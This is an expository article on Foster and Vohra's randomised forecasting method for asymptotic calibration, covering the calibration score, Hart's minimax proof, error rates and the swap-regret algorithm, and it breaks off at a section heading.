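# Randomised forecasting and asymptotic calibration: Foster and Vohra's strategy and its cost in prediction error

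## Calibration, squared error and the game against Nature

A probability forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that get a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by picking each forecast partly at random. Statisticians and game theorists have since studied how much the randomness reduces accuracy, how quickly the forecaster becomes calibrated, and whether calibration is possible without randomness.

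### Bins, frequencies and the calibration score

Foster and Vohra work from a definition of calibration that goes back to the statistician Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast was close to 30%, and likewise for other values, so that a plot of these proportions against the forecasts follows the diagonal. Dawid had in mind a forecaster who predicts each day's weather after seeing everything up to the day before, and all the methods for guaranteeing calibration rely on that feedback.

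The definition fails if the forecaster never repeats a number, because then there is no group of days to count. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, avoid this by allowing only forecasts from a finite grid fixed beforehand, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They consider this a mild restriction, since many weather forecasters give only one decimal place. The rounds that received the same forecast form a bin. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, reproduce a real example from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In June 2019, the site's 10% bin had 107,962 observations, and the events had happened 9% of the time.

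For each grid value p, write n(p) for the number of rounds in its bin and f(p) for the frequency of 1s among them, where 1 stands for rain and 0 for no rain. After T rounds the calibration score is

K = sum over p of (n(p)/T) × (f(p) − p)².

Suppose a forecaster covers 100 days. It rains on 24 of the 60 days with a forecast of 0.3, and on 32 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.8. The 0.8 forecasts match the observed frequency exactly. The 0.3 forecasts are 0.1 below the observed frequency of 0.4 and cover 60% of the days, so the calibration score is K = 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if K goes to zero as the number of days T grows.

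Work on the speed of calibration usually measures the error differently. It takes the absolute difference between the number of 1s that occurred in each bin and the number forecast, n(p) × p, and adds these differences over the bins to get the cumulative calibration error. In the example this is 6, because the forecaster in effect predicted 18 rainy days in the first bin and got 24. Dividing by T gives the average error, here 0.06. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, notes that K always lies between the square of the average error and the average error (0.0036, 0.006 and 0.06 in the example). If either K or the average error tends to zero, so does the other, but they may do so at different speeds, so a rate proved for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

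The names of the scores vary between papers, which can mislead readers comparing results. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, uses the average error as the calibration score. Mannor and Stoltz (2009), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, call K the "Brier score", a name most authors reserve for the squared error.

### Squared error and its two parts

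The squared error B compares each forecast with its own outcome. It is the average of (p − y)² over all rounds, where y is the outcome, and it carries the name of Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. If the true chance of rain is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

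q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no influence on the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q.

The same algebra works inside a bin, with the observed frequency f(p) in the place of q. The average squared error in the bin is then (f(p) − p)² plus f(p)(1 − f(p)). Weight each bin by its share of the rounds and add up. The first terms give K. The second terms give the refinement score R, which is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins. So

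B = K + R.

In the 100-day example, R = 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.208, and adding K = 0.006 gives B = 0.214. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) credit the decomposition to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). They also prove a version of it for every proper scoring rule.

A forecast sorts the day into a bin and puts a number on that bin. K measures how wrong the numbers are. R depends only on the sorting, and is the squared error that would remain if each bin were labelled with its true frequency. Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating* that no other labels for the same bins would give a smaller error.

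Foster and Vohra's standard illustration is a sequence that alternates for ever: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Three forecasters face it.

| Forecasts | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster has a single bin, in which half the outcomes are 1s, so the label is right and the variance is as large as it can be. (These values hold after an even number of rounds. After an odd number, K is 1/(4T²), which soon becomes negligible.) The second forecaster has two bins, each with the right label and only identical outcomes. The third sorts the rounds just as well but mislabels both bins by 0.1, which gives K = 0.1² = 0.01. Only the third forecaster is not calibrated, yet its squared error is 25 times smaller than the first's, so calibration alone does not show skill.

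No forecaster can guarantee that B will approach zero. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, the frequency in every bin with many forecasts is near one half, so R stays near 0.25 whatever the forecaster does. K has no such lower bound, and Foster and Vohra's guarantee concerns K.

### The game, round by round

The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, which is usually described as a game between the forecaster and Nature, a name for whatever produces the outcomes. A method that succeeds against an opponent trying to make the forecasts fail will also succeed against the weather, which is not adversarial. Each round runs as follows.

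1. Both players have the full record of past forecasts and outcomes.
2. The forecaster's method turns that record into a probability distribution over the grid: for instance, forecast 0.5 with chance two thirds and 0.7 with chance one third.
3. Nature picks the outcome, 0 or 1. Nature knows the record and the method, and can therefore work out the distribution in step 2.
4. The forecaster draws the actual forecast from that distribution, without knowing the outcome.
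5. Both players learn the forecast and the outcome, and the record grows by one entry.

Mannor and Stoltz have the two players move simultaneously, which is equivalent because neither sees the other's move before choosing their own.

The literature uses two versions of Nature. In the abstract of the 1998 paper, Nature picks the whole data sequence at the beginning of the game. An adaptive Nature instead picks each outcome in its own round, after seeing the results of earlier random draws. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe this as the common model: Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. The sequence of outcomes is then random, because each draw can influence later outcomes, and a claim about every sequence becomes a claim about every rule Nature might use to choose them. The two versions are equally strong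 against a forecaster who never randomises, because Nature can compute all the forecasts in advance and choose the most damaging sequence before round one.

The theory requires that the outcome of a round not depend on that round's random draw, even when Nature is adaptive. Suppose Nature could see the draw and made it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Every bin below 50% would then have a rain frequency of 1 and every other bin a frequency of 0, so the forecast would be wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. Nature can always do this to a forecaster that doesn't randomise, and Oakes (1985) showed that no such forecaster can be calibrated against every possible Nature.

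The restriction allows a forecast to be published before the outcome is known, as long as publishing it does not affect the outcome. A weather service can announce a 70% chance of rain in the morning because the announcement does not change the weather. Depositors, however, might well react to a published probability of a bank run, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

### What Foster and Vohra proved

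There is a randomised forecasting method for which, on every sequence of outcomes, K tends to zero almost surely as the number of rounds grows. The sequence may depend on past forecasts and outcomes.

"Almost surely" means with probability one, where the probability concerns only the forecaster's own random draws. The theorem involves no probabilities for the weather. Dawid's earlier theorem, which also contains the phrase "probability one", concerns a coherent Bayesian. Such a forecaster derives every forecast from a single probability distribution over the future, updated by the rules of probability, and must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. But that probability comes from the forecaster's own distribution, which may be badly wrong about the world.

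The method is fixed first, and any sequence may follow. For each sequence, calibration fails with probability zero, but any runs of random draws on which it fails differ from one sequence to the next. If a single run of draws worked for every sequence, a forecaster could fix that run in advance and be calibrated on every sequence without randomising, which is impossible.

"Every sequence" includes sequences with no stable frequencies. For comparison, Dawid gives a simple rule that forecasts a (r + 1)/(n + 2) chance of rain after n days, r of them rainy. This rule is calibrated whenever the overall proportion of rain converges to a limit. If rainy and dry spells alternate and each lasts several times as long as everything before it, the proportion never converges, and the rule is no longer guaranteed to be calibrated, but Foster and Vohra's method still is. Foster and Hart explain that a calibrated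 forecaster has to divide an arbitrary sequence into subsequences, one for each forecast value, so that the frequency converges within each of them. They regard this as the hard part, and matching each forecast value to the frequency in its subsequence adds little difficulty by comparison.

Most proofs begin with a weaker statement that allows a tolerance, because a fixed grid cannot do better. Suppose the grid is in tenths and each outcome is independently 1 with chance 0.25. The frequency in every much-used bin approaches 0.25, which is 0.05 from the nearest grid points, so K cannot fall below about 0.0025 in the long run. One therefore fixes a tolerance ε, chooses a fine enough grid, and looks for a method whose expected average error is at most ε in the limit. Foster and Hart call such a method ε-calibrated. Their definition takes the worst case over sequences at each horizon before letting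 the horizon grow, so the number of rounds needed does not depend on the sequence.

A bound on the expected error is weaker than an almost sure bound. It makes a large error unlikely at any given late round, but large errors could still recur forever, ever more rarely. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra bound only the expected error, to keep the argument short. An almost sure bound guarantees that, with probability one, there is a round after which the error never again exceeds the tolerance by any noticeable amount. Foster and Hart prove such a bound for their procedures using a version of the law of large numbers for dependent variables.

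Mannor and Stoltz bring the tolerance down to zero by running a series of ε-calibrated methods one after another, each for longer and with a finer grid than the last. Stage r lasts 2^r rounds and, for outcomes that are 0 or 1, has a tolerance of 2^(−r/3). Stage 9 lasts 512 rounds with a tolerance of 1/8, and stage 30 lasts about a billion rounds with a tolerance of roughly one in a thousand. The stages have to lengthen because a finer grid has more bins, and each bin needs enough rounds for its frequency to settle. The early, crude stages make up a vanishing share of the record, so the overall error falls to zero along with the tolerances. The probability that unlucky draws push the error above its bound at round T is at most 1/T². These probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so with probability one the bound fails only finitely often.

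Foster and Vohra wrote up the result in 1991 as a technical report of the University of Chicago's Graduate School of Business. Hart recalls that journals then desk-rejected it many times on the ground that the result "cannot be true". *Biometrika* published the paper in June 1998. By then other proofs were circulating, including one that Hart came up with at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem in 1995. Foster published another proof in 1999, using an algorithm almost identical to the first one he and Vohra had devised in 1991. He wrote that their original proof had been very long.

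## Why the forecaster has to randomise, and why randomising is enough

### Two counterexamples from 1985

Dawid asked whether any forecaster could be calibrated on every sequence. In his 1982 paper, he pointed out that a coherent Bayesian who notices past miscalibration cannot correct for it in later forecasts without giving up coherence. A prior that produced calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence would avoid this conflict, but Dawid thought its existence "doubtful although not impossible". Three years later, Oakes ruled it out in a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*.

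In Oakes's example, Nature works out the day's forecast x from the record and then makes it rain with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2.

The chance of rain after a forecast x is f(x), which equals x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2 and 1 − x otherwise. A forecast of 0.3 therefore leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 0.6 to a 40% chance. No forecast equals the chance that follows it, because adding 1/2 changes any number, and 1 − x equals x only at 1/2, where the first formula applies. On the days with a given forecast a, the weather behaves like repeated tosses of a coin that shows rain with chance f(a). If the number of such days keeps growing, the frequency of rain on them approaches f(a) rather than a. When forecasts are restricted to a finite grid, this must happen for at least one of them, so the forecaster is not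 calibrated. Oakes was writing about Bayesian priors, but the argument covers every method that computes a single forecast from the past record.

The gap can be tiny, though. A forecaster who says 0.501 every day faces a 49.9% chance of rain and ends up wrong by only 0.002, which most people would accept. In his comment, printed directly after the paper, Dawid rules out such small errors with a simpler rule, under which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) trace the idea back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

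Take a forecaster who states the proportion of rainy days so far, rounded to a tenth, and starts at 0.5. The first six rounds go like this:

| Round | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |

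The bin for 0.5 contains three dry days, and each of the other bins contains one rainy day. The calibration score K is the average of the last column, about 0.43. It rained on half the days, so the running average estimates the overall frequency of rain well, but the forecast in every bin is far from the frequency of rain on the days in that bin.

The same happens to any other deterministic forecaster. Under the rule, the forecast in every bin differs from the observed frequency by at least 1/2, so every squared gap is at least 1/4, and so is their weighted average K. The outcomes within each bin are identical, so the refinement score R is 0. Since B = K + R, all of the squared error comes from miscalibration.

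The failure is odd because the forecasts carry perfect information. A listener who took every forecast below 0.5 to mean rain, and every other forecast to mean a dry day, would never be wrong. The forecaster cannot exploit this, because relabelling the forecasts would create a new method, and Nature would choose a new sequence to defeat it. If the forecaster uses a computer program, another program can compute the whole sequence in advance.

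Vovk and Shafer measure the forecaster's failure on Dawid's sequence by how much money a gambler could make betting at the odds implied by the forecasts. The gambler bets on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and against it otherwise. With the right stakes, the gambler doubles the capital every round without risking debt, so one dollar becomes more than a million after twenty rounds.

A more lenient definition of calibration does not help much. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* considers a version that sorts days into two groups, those with forecasts below 0.5 and all others, and requires only that the average forecast in each group match the frequency of rain. Dawid's rule still defeats every deterministic forecaster. Both counterexamples depend on the chance of rain jumping when the forecast reaches 0.5. If that chance varied continuously with the forecast, some forecast would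 equal the chance of rain it leads to. This is why forecasters can reach certain weaker goals without randomising.

In 1985 Mark Schervish showed that every deterministic forecaster fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences. Belot goes further, using a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many days as they like. Whatever the first player adds, the second can follow Dawid's rule until one of the two groups is off by at least 0.25 on average. Doing this on every turn prevents the forecaster from ever becoming calibrated. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, so for any deterministic forecaster the sequences that lead to calibration form a meagre set.

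A meagre set can still have probability one. For example, a forecaster who always says 0.5 will, with probability one, be calibrated on the tosses of a fair coin, even though the sequences on which this forecaster succeeds form a meagre set. Whether to judge size by meagreness or by probability matters in the debate about Bayesian rationality, where Belot uses the result. It doesn't matter for a guarantee that covers every sequence, because failure on a single sequence is enough to break it.

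### What a hidden draw changes

Randomising helps only if the draw stays hidden until Nature has chosen the outcome. Foster and Hart compare this to a mixed strategy in a zero-sum game, where a player leaves the move to chance. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. A player who tosses the coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, but always loses if the opponent sees the coin first. Vovk and Shafer describe randomisation as a way to hide the forecast until the outcome is revealed.

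Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin every day to choose between 0.4 and 0.6. Nature must choose rain or no rain before the toss, so each rainy day is equally likely to fall in either bin. Over many days the two bins will have nearly the same frequency of rain. Nature can therefore no longer put all the rain in the low bins and none in the high ones, which is how Dawid's rule worked.

The coin alone does not produce calibration. If Nature makes it rain every day, both bins have a frequency of 1. The forecaster has to move to higher forecasts as rainy days accumulate, and the hard part is finding a rule for moving that works against every Nature.

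In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, V'yugin (2008) worked out how much error Nature can still force when it knows the forecaster's distribution but not the draw. Nature keeps the day dry if more than half of the probability lies on forecasts above 0.5, and makes it rain otherwise. If the possible forecasts are always at least Δ apart, the error per round keeps returning to at least Δ/4, either in the rounds with forecasts above 0.5 or in the others. For a grid of tenths, this is 0.025. A deterministic forecaster facing Dawid's rule has an error of at least 0.25 in one of the two groups, however fine the grid.

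Against this Nature, a forecaster can get the error down to exactly that level. The forecaster tosses a nearly fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.6, tilting it slightly one way or the other to bring on a wet or a dry day, so that it rains on 55% of days. The frequency of rain in each bin is then about 0.55, which is 0.05 away from the forecast. Each bin contains half the rounds, so it contributes 0.025 to the error. The remaining error is proportional to the grid spacing, so a finer grid reduces it.

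### The minimax proof

Sergiu Hart gave the simplest proof that a good rule exists against every Nature. Foster and Vohra included it in their 1998 paper, in a section headed "An argument of Sergiu Hart". Hart did not write it up formally until 2018, and his write-up appeared in 2025 in a volume honouring the economist David Gale.

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes a move for every possible record, and a mixed strategy picks one of these plans at random. If there are finitely many pure strategies, the theorem implies that a player who must reveal a mixed strategy first can guarantee as good an expected result as they could if they saw the opponent's mixed strategy before choosing.

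The game is finite if we fix the number of rounds T and restrict forecasts to the k + 1 values 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. Nature's payoff is the expected calibration error after T rounds, which the forecaster wants to keep small. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra count the pure strategies. Nature has one for each of the 2^T sequences of outcomes. A pure strategy for the forecaster assigns a forecast to each of the 2^T − 1 records that can arise before the last outcome, so the forecaster has (k + 1)^(2^T − 1) of them. An adaptive Nature has more pure strategies, but still finitely many.

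Now suppose that Nature must announce its mixed strategy before play begins, though not the results of its random draws. The forecaster's task is then easy, because the announcement gives a probability distribution over sequences, from which the forecaster can calculate the probability q of rain after any record. For example, Nature might announce that it will toss a fair coin once at the start and, depending on the result, make it rain every day or never. Then q is 0.5 on the first day and either 1 or 0 on every later day. More elaborate randomisation does not help Nature, since, as Foster and Vohra note, a lottery over distributions is itself a distribution.

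The forecaster announces q, rounded to the nearest grid point. Hart's k grid points are the midpoints of k equal intervals. For k = 10 these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Neighbouring points are 1/k apart, so rounding changes q by at most 1/(2k).

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

How large is the calibration error of a forecaster who simply rounds q? The gap between outcome and forecast on any one day has two parts:

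y − p = (q − p) + (y − q).

The part q − p comes from rounding and is at most 1/(2k) in size. Over T days it adds at most T/(2k) to the cumulative calibration error.

The part y − q is the day's surprise, which is due to chance. Given the record, it averages zero and has variance q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. Its average is zero even if past events influence later weather, so surprises on different days are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The record also determines the day's bin before the outcome arrives, so sorting the days into bins does not bias the surprises. In a bin with n days, the typical size of the summed surprises is therefore at most √n/2.

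Small bins are noisier relative to their size, so the sum over all bins is largest when the rounds spread evenly. With T/k rounds in each of k bins, chance contributes k × √(T/k)/2 = √(kT)/2. The expected cumulative error is then at most

T/(2k) + √(kT)/2.

A finer grid lowers the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds in each bin for chance to average out. For a million rounds the bounds are:

| Grid points k | Rounding | Chance | Total | Per round |
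|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 | 1.6% |

The two contributions are equal at k = T^(1/3), where each is T^(2/3)/2 and the total is T^(2/3). This total is not quite the minimum. For a million rounds, the total is smallest near k = 159, where it is about 9,450, but no choice of k lowers the exponent below 2/3.

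In Hart's version of the result, k³ rounds are enough for an average error of 1/k. By this bound, a million rounds are enough for an error of 1%, and a billion for an error of 0.1%. The constant in the bound can be reduced, because the variance q(1 − q) is well below 1/4 when rain is very likely or very unlikely. Taking this into account, Hart reduces the number of rounds for 1% to 676,600.

However, a forecaster who rounds to the nearest grid point cannot avoid the cube. If Nature draws q evenly from between 0 and 1, each bin receives about T/k rounds. The frequency in a bin needs on the order of k² rounds to settle to within 1/k, so T must be on the order of k³. To calibrate faster, the forecaster needs a better response to a known Nature than rounding. Researchers have recently found such responses, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson,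 2026) lowers the exponent of T in the bound from 0.667 to 0.663.

### Reversing the order of play

So far the forecaster has a good reply to each mixed strategy that Nature might announce. The calibration theorem requires a single strategy, chosen without any announcement, that is good against all of them. The first claim does not ordinarily imply the second, because the good reply may differ from one mixed strategy to another.

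The minimax theorem justifies this step. If the forecaster can keep the expected error at or below T^(2/3) against every strategy that Nature announces, then the forecaster has a single mixed strategy that keeps it there whatever Nature does. Hart points out that the step would fail if players could not mix their strategies or if they had infinitely many pure strategies. In matching pennies, each side of the coin has a winning reply, but neither side wins against both, so the players must be allowed to mix. In a game with infinitely many pure strategies, where the player who names the higher integer wins, every choice also has a winning reply, but no mixture of integers is safe.

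The forecaster's method becomes random only at this reversal. A forecaster who knows Nature's strategy rounds q and doesn't need to randomise. The strategy that works against every Nature is a random choice among deterministic rules. Each rule fails on its own version of Dawid's sequence, but the mixture succeeds because the rules fail on different sequences. With a million rounds and 100 grid points, the expected average error is at most 1% on any fixed sequence. The rules with an average error above 10% on that sequence must therefore have a total probability below one tenth, since otherwise they alone would raise the expected error above 1%.

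Foster and Vohra quote a 1985 comment on Oakes's paper in which Schervish had suggested something like this. He wrote that the more forecasts Nature tries to discredit at once, "the more flexibility all forecasters have to try to look good."

The mixed strategy picks a complete rule before the first round, whereas in the game described earlier the forecaster makes a new draw every round. Hart resolves this difference with a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. For players who remember everything that has happened, any mixture of complete plans is equivalent to some method of making a new draw each round based on the record so far. Nature therefore gains nothing from watching the early forecasts and trying to guess which rule the forecaster picked.

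Hart's write-up and Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey give different bounds. Foster and Vohra measure the error by K, which squares the gaps. In the last displayed formula of their proof, they multiply (1/k)² by the expected share of rounds in each bin and add up over the bins. The shares sum to 1, so the result is 1/k², but they print 1/k. The printed bound is correct but loose. For k = 100, it allows a K of 0.01, while the sum gives a bound of 0.0001.

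### When nobody knows how long the game will last

The strategy depends on the horizon T, which determines both the grid and the game to solve. A weather service has no last day, so the forecaster needs a method that works without a fixed horizon. Doubling stages like those of Mannor and Stoltz also solve this problem. In stage r, the forecaster plays a separate game of 2^r rounds with about 2^(r/3) grid points.

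Errors from different stages may partly cancel when their bins overlap, but the total error cannot exceed the sum of the stages' errors. Stage r contributes at most (2^r)^(2/3), so each stage's bound is about 1.59 times the previous one. The bounds therefore sum to at most about 2.7 times the last one, and this total still grows like T^(2/3). After stages 0 to 19, which make up 1,048,575 rounds, the total bound is about 17,600, or 1.7% per round. A forecaster who knew the horizon from the start could guarantee about 10,300, or 1% per round.

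This calculation applies at the end of a stage. To cover the rounds in between, we can define each game's payoff as the largest error at any point during the stage. By a standard inequality for sums of surprises, this at most doubles the chance part of the bound, so the exponent does not change.

The more possible outcomes there are, the more slowly the grid spacing can shrink from stage to stage. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) uses the same doubling stages for forecasts with d dimensions, where d is one less than the number of outcomes. The tolerance in stage r is (d/2^r)^(1/(d+2)). For rain or no rain, d is 1 and the tolerance falls as the inverse cube root of the stage length. For rain, snow or dry weather, d is 2 and the tolerance falls only as the inverse fourth root, because a two-dimensional grid has many more points.

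### A proof without an algorithm

The argument proves that a calibrated strategy exists but does not show how to construct one. Hart points this out, as do Foster and Hart in their work on calibeating. In principle, linear programming finds the best mixed strategies in any finite zero-sum game, but it is not feasible for a game of a million rounds. With forecasts in tenths from 0 to 1, the forecaster already has 11^1023 pure strategies in a game of only ten rounds.

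The forecaster cannot use the rounding rule directly, because the rule takes q as its input and real weather comes with no announcement from which to calculate q. Recent proofs with better exponents have the same problem. As *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) explains, they also start by giving the forecaster the true conditional probability in each round, then rely on the minimax theorem to remove that assumption.

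Vovk and Shafer avoid the enormous game by applying the minimax theorem to one round at a time. In each round, a gambler first announces how much to bet on or against rain for every forecast the forecaster might draw. The forecaster then looks for a distribution over the grid that leaves the gambler with almost no expected gain, whether it rains or not. If the forecaster knew the probability q of rain, forecasting q would make every bet fair. By the minimax theorem, such a distribution therefore exists even when q is unknown, with a small error because q may fall between grid points. The gambler has a strategy that makes a fortune whenever the forecasts are miscalibrated, so a forecaster who keeps the fortune from growing will be calibrated. Each round's game has only two outcomes and one forecast for each grid point, so a computer can solve it as play goes on.

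## Foster and Vohra's algorithm: leaving no forecast worth replacing

Foster and Vohra found a method that does not require solving a game. After each round, the forecaster calculates how much squared error it could have saved by replacing one past forecast with another, then solves a small set of linear equations to get the distribution for the next draw. Foster and Vohra (1997) describe the method in an appendix to *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, which they call a "telegraphic" proof, and credit the theorem to their 1991 manuscript. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) give a fuller proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

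### Regret for every pair of forecasts

Regret is the loss incurred minus the loss under some alternative. Here, for two grid values p and p′, the regret S(p → p′) is the forecaster's total squared error minus what it would have been if they had said p′ every time they said p.

Only the bin for p matters for this. It has n(p) rounds and a frequency of 1s of f(p), so saying any number x throughout would have cost n(p) × [(f(p) − x)² + f(p)(1 − f(p))]. The last term is the same for every x and drops out of the difference:

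S(p → p′) = n(p) × [(f(p) − p)² − (f(p) − p′)²].

The regret is positive when the frequency in the bin is closer to p′ than to p. Suppose the grid has only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the record after 100 rounds is as follows.

| Forecast | Rounds | Rainy | Frequency | Regret against 0 | Against 0.5 | Against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 12 | 0.4 | – | 4.5 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | −26 | – | 6 |
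| 1 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 12 | 13.5 | – |

Forecasting 0 on those 30 days gave a total squared error of 12, 1 for each rainy day. Forecasting 0.5 would have given 0.25 a day, or 7.5 in all, which is 4.5 less.

Swap regret adds up the reductions in squared error from the best replacement for each forecast. Here it is 4.5 + 6 + 13.5 = 24, so the best replacements would have cut the total squared error from 43 to 19.

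### From regret to calibration

The best replacement for p is the grid value nearest to f(p). On a grid with spacing 1/k, that value is at most 1/(2k) away, so even after the replacement the squared gap in the bin is at most 1/(4k²). Adding up over the bins and dividing by T gives

average swap regret ≤ K ≤ average swap regret + 1/(4k²).

In the example, K is 0.259. The average swap regret is 0.24 and k is 2, so the upper bound is 0.3025. A forecaster who drives the average swap regret to zero is therefore calibrated except for an error due to the coarseness of the grid, and the doubling stages remove that error by using ever finer grids.

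Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a looser grid term, (k + 1)/k², because they allow a rounding error of 1/k and count it in full for every bin instead of weighting it by the bin's share of the rounds. For a grid of tenths, this gives 0.11 instead of 0.0025. Both terms vanish as the grid gets finer, so the theorem is unaffected. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that if any number between 0 and 1 may serve as a replacement, there is no grid term and the squared calibration error equals the swap regret.

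The left-hand inequality means that every calibrated forecaster has little swap regret. One possible swap replaces every forecast with the same number. As Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out, it follows that a calibrated forecaster's squared error is in the long run no larger than that of the best constant forecast on the grid.

The converse fails, because a forecaster can beat every constant forecast without being calibrated. The forecasts 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 do so on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, but replacing 0.1 with 0 and 0.9 with 1 would remove their remaining error. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee only that no single fixed choice would have done better. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for one of these algorithms, which gives each option a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past losses.

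Their example has three options, A, B and C, and three equally long periods. A is best in the first period and B in the second, while C does so badly in both that its weight never recovers. In the third period C is the best option, but the algorithm keeps choosing B. Over the whole game C is by far the worst choice, so the algorithm compares well with every fixed option. But C would often have been better in the rounds where the algorithm chose B.

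The choice of loss matters too. Suppose it rains on 30% of the days in a bin, and the forecaster's loss is the absolute difference |p − y|. Forecasting 0.3 gives an average daily loss of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while forecasting 0 gives 0.3. A forecaster without swap regret in this loss would therefore move to 0 and lose calibration. Squared error avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule, so the best forecast for a bin is the actual frequency of rain in it. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) also derives a suitable loss from any strongly convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

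The link also extends to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) credits Foster and Vohra's 1997 paper with the result that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who relies on them has swap regret. Suppose someone thinks an umbrella is worth carrying only if the chance of rain exceeds 60%. Using the forecasts in the table, they would carry it on the 30 days with a forecast of 1, only 30% of which were rainy, and leave it at home on the other 70 days, 69% of which were rainy. They would have done better by doing the opposite every day.

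### Choosing the next forecast

Foster and Vohra look for a distribution that the replacements would leave unchanged. Simply switching to the best replacements would fail, because that is a deterministic rule and Nature can defeat any deterministic rule.

Let S⁺(p → p′) be the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise. The method draws p with probability w(p), and chooses these probabilities so that, for every grid value p,

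w(p) × (sum over p′ of S⁺(p → p′)) = sum over p′ of w(p′) × S⁺(p′ → p).

One can picture probability flowing from each value to its better replacements, at a rate proportional to the regret. The left side is the flow out of p and the right side is the flow into it. In the example, the conditions are:

- for 0: 4.5 w(0) = 12 w(1)
- for 0.5: 6 w(0.5) = 4.5 w(0) + 13.5 w(1)
- for 1: 25.5 w(1) = 6 w(0.5)

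Any two of these equations imply the third. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, the solution is w(0) = 32/95, w(0.5) = 51/95 and w(1) = 12/95, or about 0.337, 0.537 and 0.126.

The value 1 has the largest regrets, and the forecaster draws it least often. It draws 0.5 most often, because replacing either 0 or 1 with 0.5 would be an improvement. Still, it forecasts a 0 chance of rain a third of the time and a chance of 1 an eighth of the time, and this spread adds to the squared error. Foster's 1999 algorithm avoids such jumps by randomising only between two adjacent grid values.

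Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a solution always exists by turning the regrets into a random walk on the grid. In the example, dividing all regrets by 25.5, the largest total flow rate out of any value, gives the chances of each move. A walker at 1 moves to 0 with chance 0.47 and to 0.5 with chance 0.53. A walker at 0.5 moves to 1 with chance 0.24, and a walker at 0 moves to 0.5 with chance 0.18; otherwise they stay where they are. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at 0 is 0.337, at 0.5 is 0.537 and at 1 is 0.126. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on matrices without negative entries, guarantees that every such walk has a distribution that its moves leave unchanged. Foster and Vohra prove the same fact using the duality theorem of linear programming. If no regret is positive, as before the first round, every distribution satisfies the equations, so the forecaster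 may use any.

The algorithm needs little computation. According to Foster and Vohra, the most complicated step is inverting a matrix with one row for each grid value. A grid of hundredths gives 101 equations per round, which an ordinary computer solves in a fraction of a second. But the grid grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 percentage points among three outcomes, such as dry, rain and snow, and about 4.6 million ways to divide them among five.

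### Why Nature cannot drive the regrets up

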